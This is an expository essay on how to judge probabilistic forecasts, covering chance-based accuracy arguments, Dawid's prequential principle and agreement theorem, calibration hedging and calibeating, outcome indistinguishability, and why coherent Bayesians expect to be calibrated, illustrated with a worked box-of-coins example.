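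Pettigrew needed a stronger rule of choice, *Chance Dominance*, to recover the Principal Principle from truth-based accuracy. Under this rule, an option is irrational if some alternative has a higher expected value according to every possible chance function. Suppose you know that a coin has at least a 60% chance of heads, and someone offers you a bet for £1 that pays £2 on heads. Whatever the exact chance is, the expected payout is at least £1.20, so you should buy the bet. Similarly, someone who knows that a candidate's chance of winning is between 70% and 90% should not be 98% confident of a win, because a credence of 90% has a lower expected squared error for every chance in that range.

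For Steph, with a chance of 0.4, the expected squared errors are

credence 0.9: 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.81 = 0.49,

credence 0.4: 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24.

The gap is 0.25, the same number as the squared distance between 0.9 and 0.4. This is no accident, since for any chance c and credence f,

c(1 − f)² + (1 − c)f² = (f − c)² + c(1 − c),

and the last term is the same for every credence. With squared errors, then, ranking credences by their expected distance from the truth, according to a given chance function, gives the same order as ranking them by their distance from the chances. Pettigrew's two arguments condemn the same credences and disagree only about what is wrong with them. The disagreement starts to matter once the ball has gone in. Steph's 0.9 was then the better credence if truth is the standard, and 0.4 was the better one if chance is.

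### Is the argument circular?

Cariani objects that nobody would accept Chance Dominance unless they already thought that credences should follow chances. The usual rule of rational choice is to maximise expected utility, calculated with one's own credences. Calculated with Steph's credence of 0.9, the expected squared error is 0.09 for keeping that credence and 0.34 for switching to 0.4. So the usual rule favours keeping 0.9, while Chance Dominance favours 0.4. Cariani sees no reason for a Bayesian to give up the usual rule here, except a wish to vindicate principles like Lewis's. On this view, the argument begs the question, even if its conclusion is not literally one of its premises.

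Cariani also objects that Chance Dominance requires more than the Principal Principle does. The Principal Principle allows Steph to resolve the conflict between his two opinions by becoming less sure of the chance. But if the only "possible" chance is the one he believes in, Chance Dominance requires him to prefer 0.4. Pettigrew suggested counting a chance as possible if it is consistent with the person's evidence. Cariani replies with the example of Margot, whose evidence establishes one set of chances while she is certain of another. Her credences about events all match the chances she believes in, so she satisfies the Principal Principle despite misreading her evidence. Her credences still violate Chance Dominance. Someone judging forecasts might welcome that result, because Margot's credences are wrong given her evidence, but it goes beyond the principle Pettigrew set out to prove.

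Pettigrew answered a similar charge from Joyce, who argued that Chance Dominance can be justified only by deriving it from the Principal Principle and expected utility. Pettigrew thinks Chance Dominance is more basic than either, because it applies even to people who have no credences or incoherent ones, and so cannot calculate an expected utility. Pettigrew also points out that ordinary dominance, the rule in Joyce's own argument, follows from the laws of probability and expected utility, yet this does not make Joyce's argument circular. But Pettigrew concedes that there is no answer to a sceptic who asks why chances should matter at all. One could warn the sceptic that people who ignore chances will, with chance 1, end up worse off in the long run, but the sceptic can ask why that chance should matter either.

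This reply does not answer Cariani's objection, because Steph's credences are coherent and he can calculate his expected utility. But the objection weakens the proof more than it weakens the Principal Principle, which many people find more obvious than any premise offered for it. A judge can accept the principle without proof and fault Steph for ignoring a chance he thought he knew. Judging people by chances they did not know is harder to justify.

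### Chance in a deterministic world

Suppose the laws of nature and the state of the world last year together fix whether it rains today. On Lewis's account, the chance of rain today was then already 1 or 0 last year. A forecast's squared distance from the chance is therefore the same as its squared distance from the outcome, so a judge who uses chances will give every forecaster their ordinary Brier score. The same is true without determinism if the event is in the past, as with the growth on the radiologist's scan.

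Lewis thought coin tosses involve genuine chance, because air resistance depends partly on chemical bonds that form and break by chance. He was less sure that anyone could design a toss with a chance of exactly 50%, and told doubtful readers to think of radioactive decay instead. Elections and wars resemble radioactive decay much less than coin tosses do, and it is unclear how anyone could find out their chances.

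One reply is that some objective probabilities survive determinism. Hoefer (2007), in *The Third Way on Objective Probability*, defends a Humean account on which chances depend on the totality of actual events, and derives the Principal Principle for them. About half of all coin tosses land heads, and this is so even if the laws determined every one of them in advance. A chance of 0.5 could therefore exist in a deterministic world. (Bruno de Finetti, by contrast, denied that there are objective probabilities in any world.)

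One difficulty with this reply is that such probabilities belong to kinds of event, and any single event is of many kinds. A toss of a 0.8 coin from the box is also a toss of a coin from the box, and half of those land heads. The judge has to choose a description, and the fairest seems to be the one the forecaster could have given. Another difficulty is that some information about the past is no longer admissible. In a deterministic world, someone who knew the exact position and speed of the coin as it left the hand could work out how it would land, and should then ignore the 0.5. The 0.5 is the right credence only for people without that information, so this kind of chance looks much like a posterior.

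### A chance that nobody could know

Suppose instead that the coins in the box have genuine chances. A forecaster who has seen one head gives the 0.8 kind a probability of 0.8, so for a forecast f the expected squared distance from the chance is

0.8(f − 0.8)² + 0.2(f − 0.2)² = (f − 0.68)² + 0.0576.

This is smallest at f = 0.68, so a forecaster who expects a judge to use the chance should still report the posterior. This result depends on squaring the distance, as it does when the target is the realisation. With the unsquared distance from the chance, a forecast of 0.68 would have an expected penalty of 0.192, while a forecast of 0.8 would have an expected penalty of only 0.12.

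The verdicts differ once the judge learns from the secret mark which kind of coin it was. Four times in five it will be a 0.8 coin. The exaggerating forecaster who said 0.8 then gets a perfect score, and the one who said 0.68 gets a penalty of 0.0144, although both had the same information and the second used it correctly. In the remaining cases the first gets a penalty of 0.36 and the second 0.2304. Judging by chance removes the luck of the toss, but the scores still depend on which coin happened to come out of the box.

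A defender of Hájek's proposal can accept this. A lucky guess is still a true belief, even if the guesser deserves no credit, and a credence can likewise match the chance by luck. But then closeness to chance measures how well a credence turned out, not how well the forecaster reasoned. The complaint against 0.68 is fair only if the forecaster could have read the mark but didn't. Someone who judges by the posterior can make the same complaint by including the mark in the information set.

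## The case for judging a forecast only by outcomes

A judge can't grade a forecast against the chance of an election result if nobody can find out that chance. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti (1906–1985) went further and denied that there is any such chance. "Objective probability never exists", he wrote in 1931. He held that every probability is somebody's degree of belief. On this view, a judge can grade a forecast only against people's opinions or against the outcome, and only the outcome is the same for everyone.

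### De Finetti's view

In *Bruno de Finetti's Objectivity*, a lecture on this view, Philip Dawid (2018) asks for the probability that a student named Thomas will fail his statistics exam. The forecaster has Thomas's results in his other exams and every other student's results in all exams. She could use the share of his other exams that Thomas failed, the share of other students who failed statistics, the failure rate across all students and exams, or some formula that combines them. De Finetti would count all these figures as evidence, but he thought it a mistake to define the probability as any of them.

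De Finetti also explained why frequencies should influence opinions even if there are no chances behind them. Suppose someone is about to watch one coin tossed many times and thinks the order of the results doesn't matter, so that heads-heads-tails is as likely as tails-heads-heads. De Finetti proved that, if the series could go on for ever, this person's credences are exactly those of someone who believes the coin has a fixed but unknown chance of heads. The person must also be certain that their forecast for the next toss will approach the share of heads so far. The "unknown chance" is then only a convenient way to organise opinions about tosses.

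But the theorem concerns what a person must believe, and the coin may behave differently. Dawid (2004) makes this point in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World* and accepts the complaint that a theory of personal probability needs a further link with the external world. De Finetti often used the Brier score, including on football forecasts, and admitted in 1962 that comparing probabilities with events could influence his later judgements, but he still held that no fact can prove a belief right or wrong. To link probability with the world, Dawid draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, who required scientific theories to risk refutation by observation.

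On this approach, the chance of 0.8 and the posterior of 0.68 in the coin example are both parts of people's theories about the coins, and only the heads and tails are facts about the world. A forecaster is trying to "capture Nature's outcomes", in Dawid's phrase, rather than the process that generates them.

### The prequential principle

Dawid turned this into a rule for judges, the *weak prequential principle*. It applies when a forecaster gives a series of probabilities and sees each outcome before making the next forecast. The judge may use only the forecasts issued and the outcomes, not how the forecaster arrived at the probabilities or what they would have forecast if events had gone differently. A meteorologist with a supercomputer and a neighbour who guesses therefore get the same grade if they issue the same probabilities for the same events.

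The Brier score and the ECE both obey the principle. A judge breaks it by testing probabilities that the forecaster never issued as forecasts. Suppose one coin is drawn from the box and tossed repeatedly. Before the first toss, the forecaster's probability of heads is 0.5 for every toss in the series. If the coin is a 0.8 coin, about 80% of the tosses land heads, and a judge who compares this with 0.5 will find the forecaster badly wrong. But by the hundredth toss, the forecast issued was almost exactly 0.8. Dawid and Vovk use a similar example, with a coin that could have any chance of heads, to show that initial probabilities are the wrong thing to test.

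The principle also rules out judging a forecast against the posterior, the probability that the forecaster's evidence supported, because that uses something other than the forecasts and outcomes.

A judge will often want to know how surprising a bad record would be if the forecasts were good. The answer usually depends on the forecaster's whole probability model, because it involves records that did not occur and the forecasts that would have gone with them. The *strong prequential principle* requires a test that does not depend on the whole model, at least in long records. One such test uses the forecast probability f and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. It adds up f(1 − f) over successive forecasts until the total exceeds a large number B, then divides the sum of (y − f) by √B. If the outcomes occur with the forecast probabilities, the result behaves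 like a standard normal variable, whatever method the forecaster used. With B = 25 and a forecast of 0.5 for rain every day, the total passes 25 on day 101. If it rained on 61 of those days, the result is (61 − 50.5) / 5 = 2.1, and luck alone produces a result at least that far from 0 less than 4% of the time.

Dawid and Vovk also give an example of a test that fails the strong principle. Two forecasters predict a series of measurements. One thinks that each value is half the previous one plus random noise, and the other thinks that after the first measurement the values are independent and average 2. Every measurement turns out to be 4, so from the second measurement onwards both forecasters issue the same forecast, a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1. A judge then calculates how probable it was, at the start, that the last measurement would be at least 4. The probability is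 0.00027 under the first forecaster's model and 0.023 under the second's. The test gives different results even though the forecasts and outcomes are identical, so someone who accepts the strong principle will reject it.

Dawid and Vovk found that many tests obey the strong principle, and they used betting to explain why. In their explanation, the forecaster trades tickets that pay £1 if the event occurs, at a price equal to the forecast. A gambler can buy or sell any number of tickets but must never risk going into debt. If the forecasts are good, the gambler has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 100, so doing so is strong evidence against the forecaster. In the coin example, the exaggerating forecaster prices a ticket at £0.80 after a head, when it is worth £0.68 on average. A gambler who keeps selling these tickets in small numbers will get rich, and the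 judge can see this from the prices and results alone.

### Dawid's agreement theorem

Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, proved that in a certain sense outcomes show what the right forecast was. This responds to the obvious objection that they only show whether a forecaster did well or badly.

The result depends on a demanding form of calibration. An easy form requires only that the average forecast approach the overall share of days on which the event occurs. If rain and dry weather alternate, a forecaster who says 50% every day satisfies this while missing an obvious pattern. Vovk (2006), in *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction*, describes a worse case. A forecaster says 50% on the first day and afterwards gives a probability of 1 to a repeat of the previous day's outcome. The errors cancel, so their sum never exceeds 0.5 in either direction.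 Over 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, someone who correctly says 50% every time can expect a sum of around 40 in one direction or the other. But the copying forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.5 on such tosses, twice as bad as the 0.25 for saying 50%.

Dawid therefore tests subsequences as well. A *selection rule* decides, before each day's outcome is known, whether that day counts. The rule may use all previous outcomes and also the forecasts, which the kind of forecasting system Dawid considers computes from those outcomes. The rule must be computable, meaning that a computer program could apply it. In the 2018 lecture, Dawid gives the example of selecting prime-numbered weekdays that come straight after two wet and two dry days and have a forecast above 0.6.

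Forecasts pass if, for every computable rule that selects infinitely many days, the difference between the average forecast and the share of events on those days tends to zero. The forecaster who says 50% in alternating weather fails on the days after a dry day. The one who copies yesterday's weather will usually fail on the days after a wet day. There are infinitely many rules, but each is a finite program, so one could in principle list them. This is why a forecaster with a correct probability model passes all of them at once with probability 1.

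Dawid's theorem is that if two computable forecasting systems both pass on the same series of outcomes, the difference between their forecasts tends to 0. To see why, suppose one forecast were more than 0.1 above the other on infinitely many days. A program can compute both forecasts, so "select the days when the first forecast is more than 0.1 higher" is one of the rules. On those days the two average forecasts differ by at least 0.1 and can't both approach the same share of rainy days, so one of the systems fails. The same argument works for any gap greater than 0.

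The two forecasters need not share a prior or a method, and the events need not be repetitions of one experiment. Dawid suggests that the values they agree on are the objectively correct forecasts for those outcomes, but these values depend on what information the forecasts and the selection rules may use. Suppose, for example, that someone draws a new coin from the box each time and tosses it twice, and the forecast is for the second toss.

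| What forecasters and selection rules may use | Forecasts that pass |
|---|---|
| Earlier cases only | 0.5 |
| Also the first toss of the present coin | 0.68 after heads, 0.32 after tails |
| Also the secret mark on the coin | 0.8 or 0.2 |

A forecast of 0.5 passes until the judge can select the cases that began with heads, and 0.68 passes until the judge can select the marked coins. The forecasts that pass are the posteriors for the three information sets, but the judge does not need to know the mix of coins in the box, because a forecaster with the wrong mix would fail the test. So the theorem lets anyone with an endless supply of outcomes decide whose prior to use. It also explains how a probability of 0.68 can be objective in a deterministic world, since the right forecasts depend on the information available and might all be 0 or 1 only when there is enough of it.

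The theorem is much less useful for judging a real record. It guarantees agreement only in the limit, so a forecaster can give worthless forecasts for a million days and still pass. No test of this kind can refute a single forecast strictly between 0 and 1, as Dawid acknowledges, and a definitive test of a whole theory typically takes infinitely many observations. No program can find the correct forecasts for every series, and for some series no computable forecasts pass. *Practical foundations for probability* (Höltgen, 2024) instead uses a calibration criterion for finite sets of predictions, which is closer to what a judge of actual forecasters can check.

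Betting provides a stricter test than selection rules. Vovk and Shen note in *Prequential Randomness* that Dawid borrowed selection rules from Richard von Mises's theory of randomness, which Jean Ville had shown to be inadequate. Ville instead let a gambler bet, as in the ticket game. Forecasts that survive every computable betting strategy also pass the calibration test, so the agreement theorem still applies to them.

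### A forecaster who knows nothing

A more serious objection is that a forecaster can pass a calibration test without knowing anything about the events.

An adversary who chooses the outcomes can defeat any forecaster who follows a fixed method. In an example that Vovk credits to Dawid, it rains if the forecast probability of rain is below 50% and stays dry otherwise, so every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points. It always rains after a forecast of 30%, for example, and never after one of 60%. Learning from experience doesn't help, because the adversary sees or can compute each forecast before choosing the weather.

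Dawid proved in 1982 that coherent Bayesians are certain they will be calibrated in the long run. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that for any prior there are patterns of weather in which this confidence is misplaced. The example uses a gentler adversary, which makes rain 40% likely when the forecast is 60% and makes every other forecast wrong in a similar way.

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who chooses at random between two or more numbers can guarantee that the stated probabilities come as close as anyone likes to the observed frequencies, whatever the weather. This holds even if an adversary who knows the forecaster's method and the odds sets the weather, as long as the adversary must do so without knowing which number comes up.

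*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) traces the guarantee to making each new error tend to cancel past ones. Suppose the forecaster uses only multiples of 10%. So far it has rained on 50% of the days with a forecast of 40%, an error of +0.1, and on 30% of the days with a forecast of 50%, an error of −0.2. The forecaster now says 40% with probability 2/3 and 50% with probability 1/3, which makes the forecast with the larger past error less likely. For each forecast, the product of its past error and the new error it would make today is positive if today adds to the old error and negative if today offsets it.

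| | Forecast 40% (probability 2/3) | Forecast 50% (probability 1/3) | Expected product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | −0.2 × 0.5 = −0.10 | 0.007 |
| Dry | 0.1 × (−0.4) = −0.04 | −0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.10 | 0.007 |

The expected product is the same in both rows, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing one kind of weather over the other. The expected product is also close to 0, and a finer scale of forecasts brings it closer. If some forecast has no past error, the forecaster can use that one. Otherwise, a suitable pair of neighbouring forecasts always exists, because it can't rain on fewer than 0% of the days with a forecast of 0, or on more than 100% of the days with a forecast of 1, so somewhere in between the error changes from positive to negative.

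Foster and Hart call the method "backcasting" because all it does is repair the past record, without using any meteorology. They also suggest that good calibration is less impressive in practice because it is so easy to achieve. The website FiveThirtyEight, for example, published 107,962 forecasts of about 10%, and the events occurred 9% of the time. Foster and Hart don't accuse the site of hedging, but they think nobody should be surprised by such good calibration.

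The forecaster doesn't need to randomise if the judge smooths the test, so that forecasts of 49.9% and 50% count as nearly the same. Dawid's adversary relies on the sudden jump at 50%. A forecaster who hovers around 50% gets rain about half the time, so a smoothed test shows a good match. Foster and Hart prove that methods that don't randomise can guarantee smoothed calibration in general, even if the adversary sees each forecast before choosing the outcome.

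The betting test has the same weakness. Vovk describes a gambler who must announce in advance how many tickets to buy or sell at each possible price, with no sudden jumps. The forecaster looks for a price at which the gambler would do neither. If there isn't one, the forecaster sets the price at £1 when the gambler would always buy and at £0 when the gambler would always sell. The gambler therefore never makes any money. In the coin example, a gambler who knows about the box sells after a head if the price is above £0.68 and buys if it is below. A forecaster who has never heard of the box will therefore settle on 0.68.

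So the ignorant forecaster's number is right in this case because the gambler knew the answer. More generally, someone who passes a test they know in advance has shown that their forecasts fit the outcomes by that test's standard, but not that they know anything the judge hadn't already built into the test. A judge who obeys the prequential principle can't disqualify them for ignorance and has to look for a different measure.

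### Beating another forecaster

*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) recommends the Brier score, which can separate two calibrated forecasters when one knows more than the other, as in the coin example. Nobody can guarantee a score near 0 whatever the weather, because if each day's rain is like the toss of a fair coin, even the best forecaster will average 0.25. A low score therefore requires telling wet days from dry ones, which a forecaster can't do by hedging.

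A forecaster with no expertise can exploit a badly calibrated expert. Suppose wet and dry days alternate, and the expert says 75% before each wet day and 25% before each dry one, for a Brier score of 0.0625. A rival hears each forecast and replaces it with the share of rainy days among the earlier days on which the expert said the same thing. After the first few days, the rival says 100% before wet days and 0% before dry ones, and the rival's average score tends to 0. Foster and Hart call this *calibeating*. In the long run, the rival's score is lower than the expert's by at least the part of the expert's score that comes from poor calibration, whatever the weather. But the rival relies on the expert's forecasts to tell wet days from dry ones.

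These results concern squared errors. In *Proper Calibeating*, whose latest version is from June 2026, Foster and Hart ask whether they survive under other proper scoring rules. For calibration they do. The calibration error under any bounded proper rule, meaning one whose penalties have an upper limit, is at most a constant times the square root of the calibration error under the Brier score, so if the second tends to 0, so does the first. A judge can't catch a hedging forecaster by measuring calibration with another bounded rule. (The logarithmic score is unbounded, so the result doesn't cover it.)

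Calibeating doesn't carry over from one scoring rule to another in the same way. Foster and Hart construct two perfectly calibrated series of forecasts, one of which calibeats the other under the Brier score but not under the spherical score, another bounded proper rule. The value of a given way of sorting days can depend on the rule. A rival can calibeat a reference forecaster under all bounded proper rules at once by grouping the days by both their own forecast and the reference forecast, and matching the frequency of rain within each group. The simpler method of copying past frequencies works for rules whose penalties change smoothly enough with the forecast, but not for every bounded rule.

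Foster and Hart also show why calibration is useful even though it is not a sign of expertise. Someone who treats calibrated forecasts as true probabilities will do at least as well in the long run as if they had used any fixed rule for reinterpreting the numbers. This holds for every bounded measure of gains and losses. The 2021 paper describes a large online retailer whose old forecasting model was uncalibrated, so the staff who placed orders had learned to buy more than it indicated. When a more accurate and calibrated model replaced it, the company lost money until the staff stopped buying extra.

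### Outcome indistinguishability

Most of these results are about long series of forecasts. A hospital that estimates each patient's probability of surviving for five years has a different problem, because its patients are all different and each has only one outcome. If the hospital knew only each patient's age and the shape of the tumour, it could count survivors among similar patients. With a full genome for each patient, no two are alike, so the hospital has no group of similar patients in which to count survivors.

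Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, propose to judge the hospital's predictor by whether its simulated outcomes look like real ones. Take a random patient i, whose actual outcome is y. Let p(i) be the predictor's probability of survival, and let ỹ be a simulated outcome that equals 1 with probability p(i) and 0 otherwise. A test A is a program that looks at a patient and an outcome and answers 1 or 0. The predictor is *outcome indistinguishable*, for a stated class of tests and a tolerance ε, if every test A in the class satisfies

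|P(A(i, y) = 1) − P(A(i, ỹ) = 1)| ≤ ε.

In words, no test in the class answers 1 noticeably more often on real outcomes than on simulated ones, or the reverse.

Suppose each coin represents a patient, with the first toss as the only information on file and the second toss as the outcome. The test outputs 1 if both tosses land heads, which for real coins has probability 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34. A predictor that gives 0.68 after heads and 0.32 after tails has the same simulated figure, 0.34. The figure is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for the exaggerating predictor, which gives 0.8 and 0.2, and 0.25 for a predictor that always gives 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.05, the test rejects the last two predictors.

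Dwork and colleagues describe four levels of the standard by imagining a medical board that audits the predictor. At the lowest level, the board sees only patients and outcomes. At the second, it also sees the prediction for each sampled patient, and the standard becomes roughly equivalent to *multicalibration*, calibration within every group of patients in a stated collection. At the third, the board can obtain a prediction for any patient, real or invented, and at the highest, it can read the predictor's code.

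A predictor that meets either of the two lower standards always exists, however complicated the real causes of survival are, and it need not be much more complex than the tests themselves. The two higher standards can also be met, but this can require far larger predictors. Tests are much harder to satisfy when they have access to the predictor, so Dwork and colleagues argue that auditors of the risk scores used in American courts should be able to query the program, not just inspect its past predictions.

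A predictor can meet this standard without matching any individual's own probability. Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and the other half are certain to die, but no test in the class can distinguish the two groups. A predictor that gives everyone 0.5 then meets the standard, although it differs from every patient's own probability by 0.5. The tests would give the same results if every patient instead had a 50% chance of survival. Dwork and colleagues conclude that we cannot determine from outcomes even whether the underlying probabilities are all 0 or 1.

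Two acceptable predictors can also disagree about the same patient. Suppose one predictor always gives a second toss a 0.5 probability of heads, while another gives 0.68 after heads and 0.32 after tails. If the class contains only tests that ignore the first toss, both pass, since both give an average probability of 0.5. Adding the test for two heads favours the second predictor. Adding a test that uses the secret mark then counts against it, because it gives the 0.8 coins an average probability of only 0.608. Dawid's theorem avoids such disagreements by allowing every computable selection rule and an infinite series of outcomes. A hospital has a limited number of patients and tests, so someone must decide which differences between patients the tests should detect.

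## When posteriors and population frequencies agree

Someone who judges forecasts by the posterior and someone who judges them by outcomes often use the same number. In the box of coins, the posterior probability that a coin lands heads again after one head is 0.68, and in a large group of coins that land heads once, 68% land heads again. The two figures agree as long as the prior matches the contents of the box. Here the prior of 0.5 is also the share of 0.8 coins, so the same calculation gives both the belief about a single coin and the share of the group.

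### Averaging over cases with the same forecast

Forecasters don't always report the exact posterior, and they often give the same probability to cases with different evidence, but a weaker form of the agreement still holds. Suppose the forecaster sees two tosses of each of 1,000 coins and then forecasts the third. The expected counts are as follows.

| First two tosses | Coins | Posterior for heads | Heads on third toss |
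|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 340 | 0.765 | 260 |
| One of each | 320 | 0.5 | 160 |
| Two tails | 340 | 0.235 | 80 |

One forecaster says 0.6 whenever at least one of the two tosses landed heads. This covers 660 coins, of which 420 land heads on the third toss, a share of 0.636. The average posterior for the same coins is (340 × 0.765 + 320 × 0.5) / 660, which is also 0.636, because 340 × 0.765 is the 260 heads in the first row. The forecast is therefore 0.036 too low whether the judge compares it with outcomes or with posteriors.

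To put this generally, let Y be the realisation, I the information about a case, and p the posterior. Then p = E[Y | I], where E stands for an average over the population. If the forecast q depends only on I,

E[Y | q] = E[ E[Y | I] | q ] = E[p | q].

In words, among cases with forecast q, the share in which the event occurs equals the average posterior. The first step uses the tower rule, which averages first over cases with the same information and then over all the kinds of information that lead to the forecast q. A forecaster is calibrated to outcomes if E[Y | q] = q and calibrated to posteriors if E[p | q] = q, so the two properties are equivalent in the population. The ECE and Leznik's SMECE are then equal too, although they can differ by chance in a small sample.

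The equality holds for averages, not for single forecasts. A forecast of 0.636 for all 660 coins would be perfectly calibrated by either standard, but it would be 0.128 below the posterior for coins with two heads and 0.136 above it for the others.

The equality can also fail if the forecaster knows something that the posterior leaves out. A forecaster who reads the secret mark says 0.8 for every 0.8 coin, and 80% of those coins land heads. But if the judge computes posteriors from a single toss of each coin, the posteriors for the 0.8 coins average only 0.608. The forecaster then has an ECE of 0 but a SMECE of 0.192, so the judge would fault the forecaster for being better informed.

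Van Fraassen proved a version of the averaging result from frequencies alone in *Calibration* (1983). His forecaster puts each day into exactly one class, such as overcast days in December, and announces the share of rainy days in that class as the probability of rain. All the days with a forecast of 30% then come from classes in which it rains on 30% of days, so it rains on 30% of them overall. But the shares must be correct for the days under review. A forecaster who relies on long-run records can classify every day correctly and still look badly calibrated if the days under review are unrepresentative.

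### A forecaster with the wrong prior

Posteriors and frequencies differ when the prior does not match the population. Suppose 900 of 1,000 coins are 0.2 coins and the other 100 are 0.8 coins, but the forecaster still assumes the two kinds are equally common. On the first toss, 80 of the 0.8 coins and 180 of the 0.2 coins land heads. Of these 260 coins, 64 + 36 = 100 land heads again, a share of 0.385, while the forecaster gives a probability of 0.68.

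The forecaster calculated correctly, since 0.68 is the right posterior for that prior. A judge who assumes the same prior will also get 0.68 and will give the forecaster a perfect SMECE of 0. But the ECE is 0.154, because the forecasts are too high after tails as well (0.32, when the true share is 0.216). So a judge who uses the posterior as a target needs some way to check the prior, such as looking at outcomes or counting the coins in the box.

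A forecaster who is unsure of the mix can learn it. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that half the coins are 0.2 coins and that nine-tenths are. Her forecast after one head would be 0.58. She watches someone draw twenty other coins and toss each once, and only five land heads. This result is about 14 times as probable under the second mix as under the first, so she becomes 93% confident of the second. The next time a coin lands heads, her forecast for its second toss is 0.42, and with more experience it will approach 0.385.

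### Ideal for whom?

Even with the right prior, the right forecast depends on what the forecaster knows. In the original box, a forecast of 0.5 before any toss and a forecast of 0.68 after one head are both calibrated. Statisticians have defined the ideal forecast in two ways, and only one definition takes the forecaster's information into account.

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, assume that each outcome is drawn from a true probability distribution and that the forecaster never has more information about the outcome than this distribution reflects. The ideal forecaster reports the true distribution. For the coins, this would be the chance, 0.8 or 0.2, so a forecaster would have to read the mark to be ideal.

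They use this model to test a common method of checking forecasts of quantities such as temperature. Each forecast is a probability distribution, and the check uses the *probability integral transform* (PIT), the probability the forecast gave to values no higher than the one that occurred. If the distributions are right, a tenth of the outcomes fall in the lowest tenth of their forecast distributions, a tenth in the next, and so on, so a histogram of PIT values is flat.

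In the simulation, nature's distribution each day is normal with variance 1 and a mean μ that varies from day to day. Think of μ as everything anyone could know about the state of the atmosphere. The daily values of μ themselves follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Three of the forecasters were:

- the *ideal* forecaster, who knows μ and reports nature's distribution;
- the *climatological* forecaster, who ignores μ and reports the long-run distribution of outcomes, which has mean 0 and variance 2;
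- the *unfocused* forecaster, who knows μ but reports an even mixture of nature's distribution and a copy of it shifted up or down by 1 at random.

Over 10,000 simulated days, all three forecasters had essentially flat PIT histograms. The unfocused forecaster's histogram is flat because the upward and downward shifts cancel. Gneiting and colleagues found this disconcerting because so many people relied on the PIT. They recommend looking for the *sharpest*, or most concentrated, of the calibrated forecasts.

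Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, later defined "ideal" relative to an information set, as Holzmann and Eulert do, so that an ideal forecast is a posterior. Under this definition, the climatological forecaster is ideal too, relative to no information. The unfocused forecaster is not ideal relative to any information set. For example, on the yes-or-no question of whether the outcome will be above 3, it gives an average probability of 2.9%, but such outcomes occur only 1.7% of the time.

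Gneiting and Ranjan prove that no forecaster can pass the PIT check in this way for yes-or-no events. A probability forecast passes it exactly when it is calibrated in the ordinary sense, which is equivalent to being ideal relative to the information in the forecast itself. Every calibrated forecast of a yes-or-no event is therefore the right posterior for someone who knows only the forecast. The forecaster who said 0.636 for 660 coins gave the right posterior for someone who knows only that at least one toss landed heads. According to *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024), a user with no other relevant information should take such a forecast "as is". In *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021), Gneiting and Resin call this kind of calibration the universal standard for yes-or-no outcomes.

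Calibration can show that a forecast is the right posterior for someone, but the forecaster may have known more than that person. A judge can check whether one forecaster missed something another knew by grouping the cases by both forecasts. Suppose one person reads the mark on each coin and another sees only the first toss. Each is calibrated when judged separately, but among the coins for which the first says 0.8 and the second says 0.68, 80% land heads. In *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Strähl and Ziegel (2015) call a forecaster *cross-ideal* if the forecast is ideal relative to everyone's combined information. The person who read the mark is cross-ideal and the other is not. This comparison needs a great deal of data. In one of their simulations, a forecaster who knew the true probability in every case passed a test of this kind only 11% of the time with 10,000 cases,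 and 85% with a million.

When two forecasters have different information, averaging their forecasts doesn't combine that information properly. If each sees a different toss of the same coin and both tosses land heads, both forecast 0.68, so the average is also 0.68. The table above shows that the right forecast for someone who saw both tosses is 0.765. After two tails, the average is 0.32, but the right forecast is 0.235. Gneiting and Ranjan prove that a weighted average of calibrated forecasts is never calibrated, provided every forecast has some weight and no two are always equal. A judge who uses the average of several experts' probabilities as a target should therefore expect it to be too cautious, even if every expert is calibrated.

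### Why a Bayesian expects to be calibrated

The averaging result holds for any probability distribution, including one that exists only in the forecaster's head. Dawid used this fact in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* to prove that a coherent forecaster must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. *Coherent* here means that the forecaster's probabilities for every possible course of the weather obey the laws of probability, and that each day's forecast is the posterior given everything known so far. The certainty extends to any endless series of days that someone selects without knowing their outcomes in advance. (Dawid's 1985 agreement theorem uses the same kind of selection.)

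The proof looks at the daily error, which is the outcome minus the forecast. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the error averages 0 whatever has happened before, so errors on different days are uncorrelated. Each has a variance of at most 1/4. The average error over n selected days therefore has a variance of at most 1/(4n), which tends to 0. To show that the average error itself tends to 0 with probability 1, Dawid divides the error on the first selected day by 1, on the second by 2, and so on, and adds up the results. The variance of this sum never exceeds

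¼ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/24 ≈ 0.41.

By a standard theorem, the sum then converges with probability 1, and whenever it converges, the plain average error tends to 0.

All these probabilities are the forecaster's own, so a forecaster who is sure of the wrong mix of coins is as certain of being calibrated as one who has the mix right.

Dawid thought the theorem damaged the theory of coherence. Suppose a forecaster gives a median for each day's maximum temperature, a value the temperature is equally likely to be above or below. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the results should look like tosses of a fair coin. The forecaster therefore gives a probability of less than one in a billion to the temperature exceeding the median on 80 or more of the first 100 days. Real forecasters often have records nearly this bad, and no sensible person is certain of avoiding one. But a coherent forecaster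 must give long-run miscalibration a probability of exactly 0. That conflicts with what Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, which Dawid extends to forbid a probability of 0 for anything that might realistically happen.

It also seems to rule out learning from a bad record. A forecaster whose 30% forecasts have come true only 20% of the time might decide to say 20% from now on. But the forecaster already knew the record when choosing 30%, so the same information would now support two different probabilities. Dawid writes, "If you wish to recalibrate sequential forecasts, you are being incoherent". He concludes that people should treat their own probabilities as tentatively as they would a computer system for medical diagnosis, and replace them if they fail. He admits that the replacement is not guaranteed to do better.

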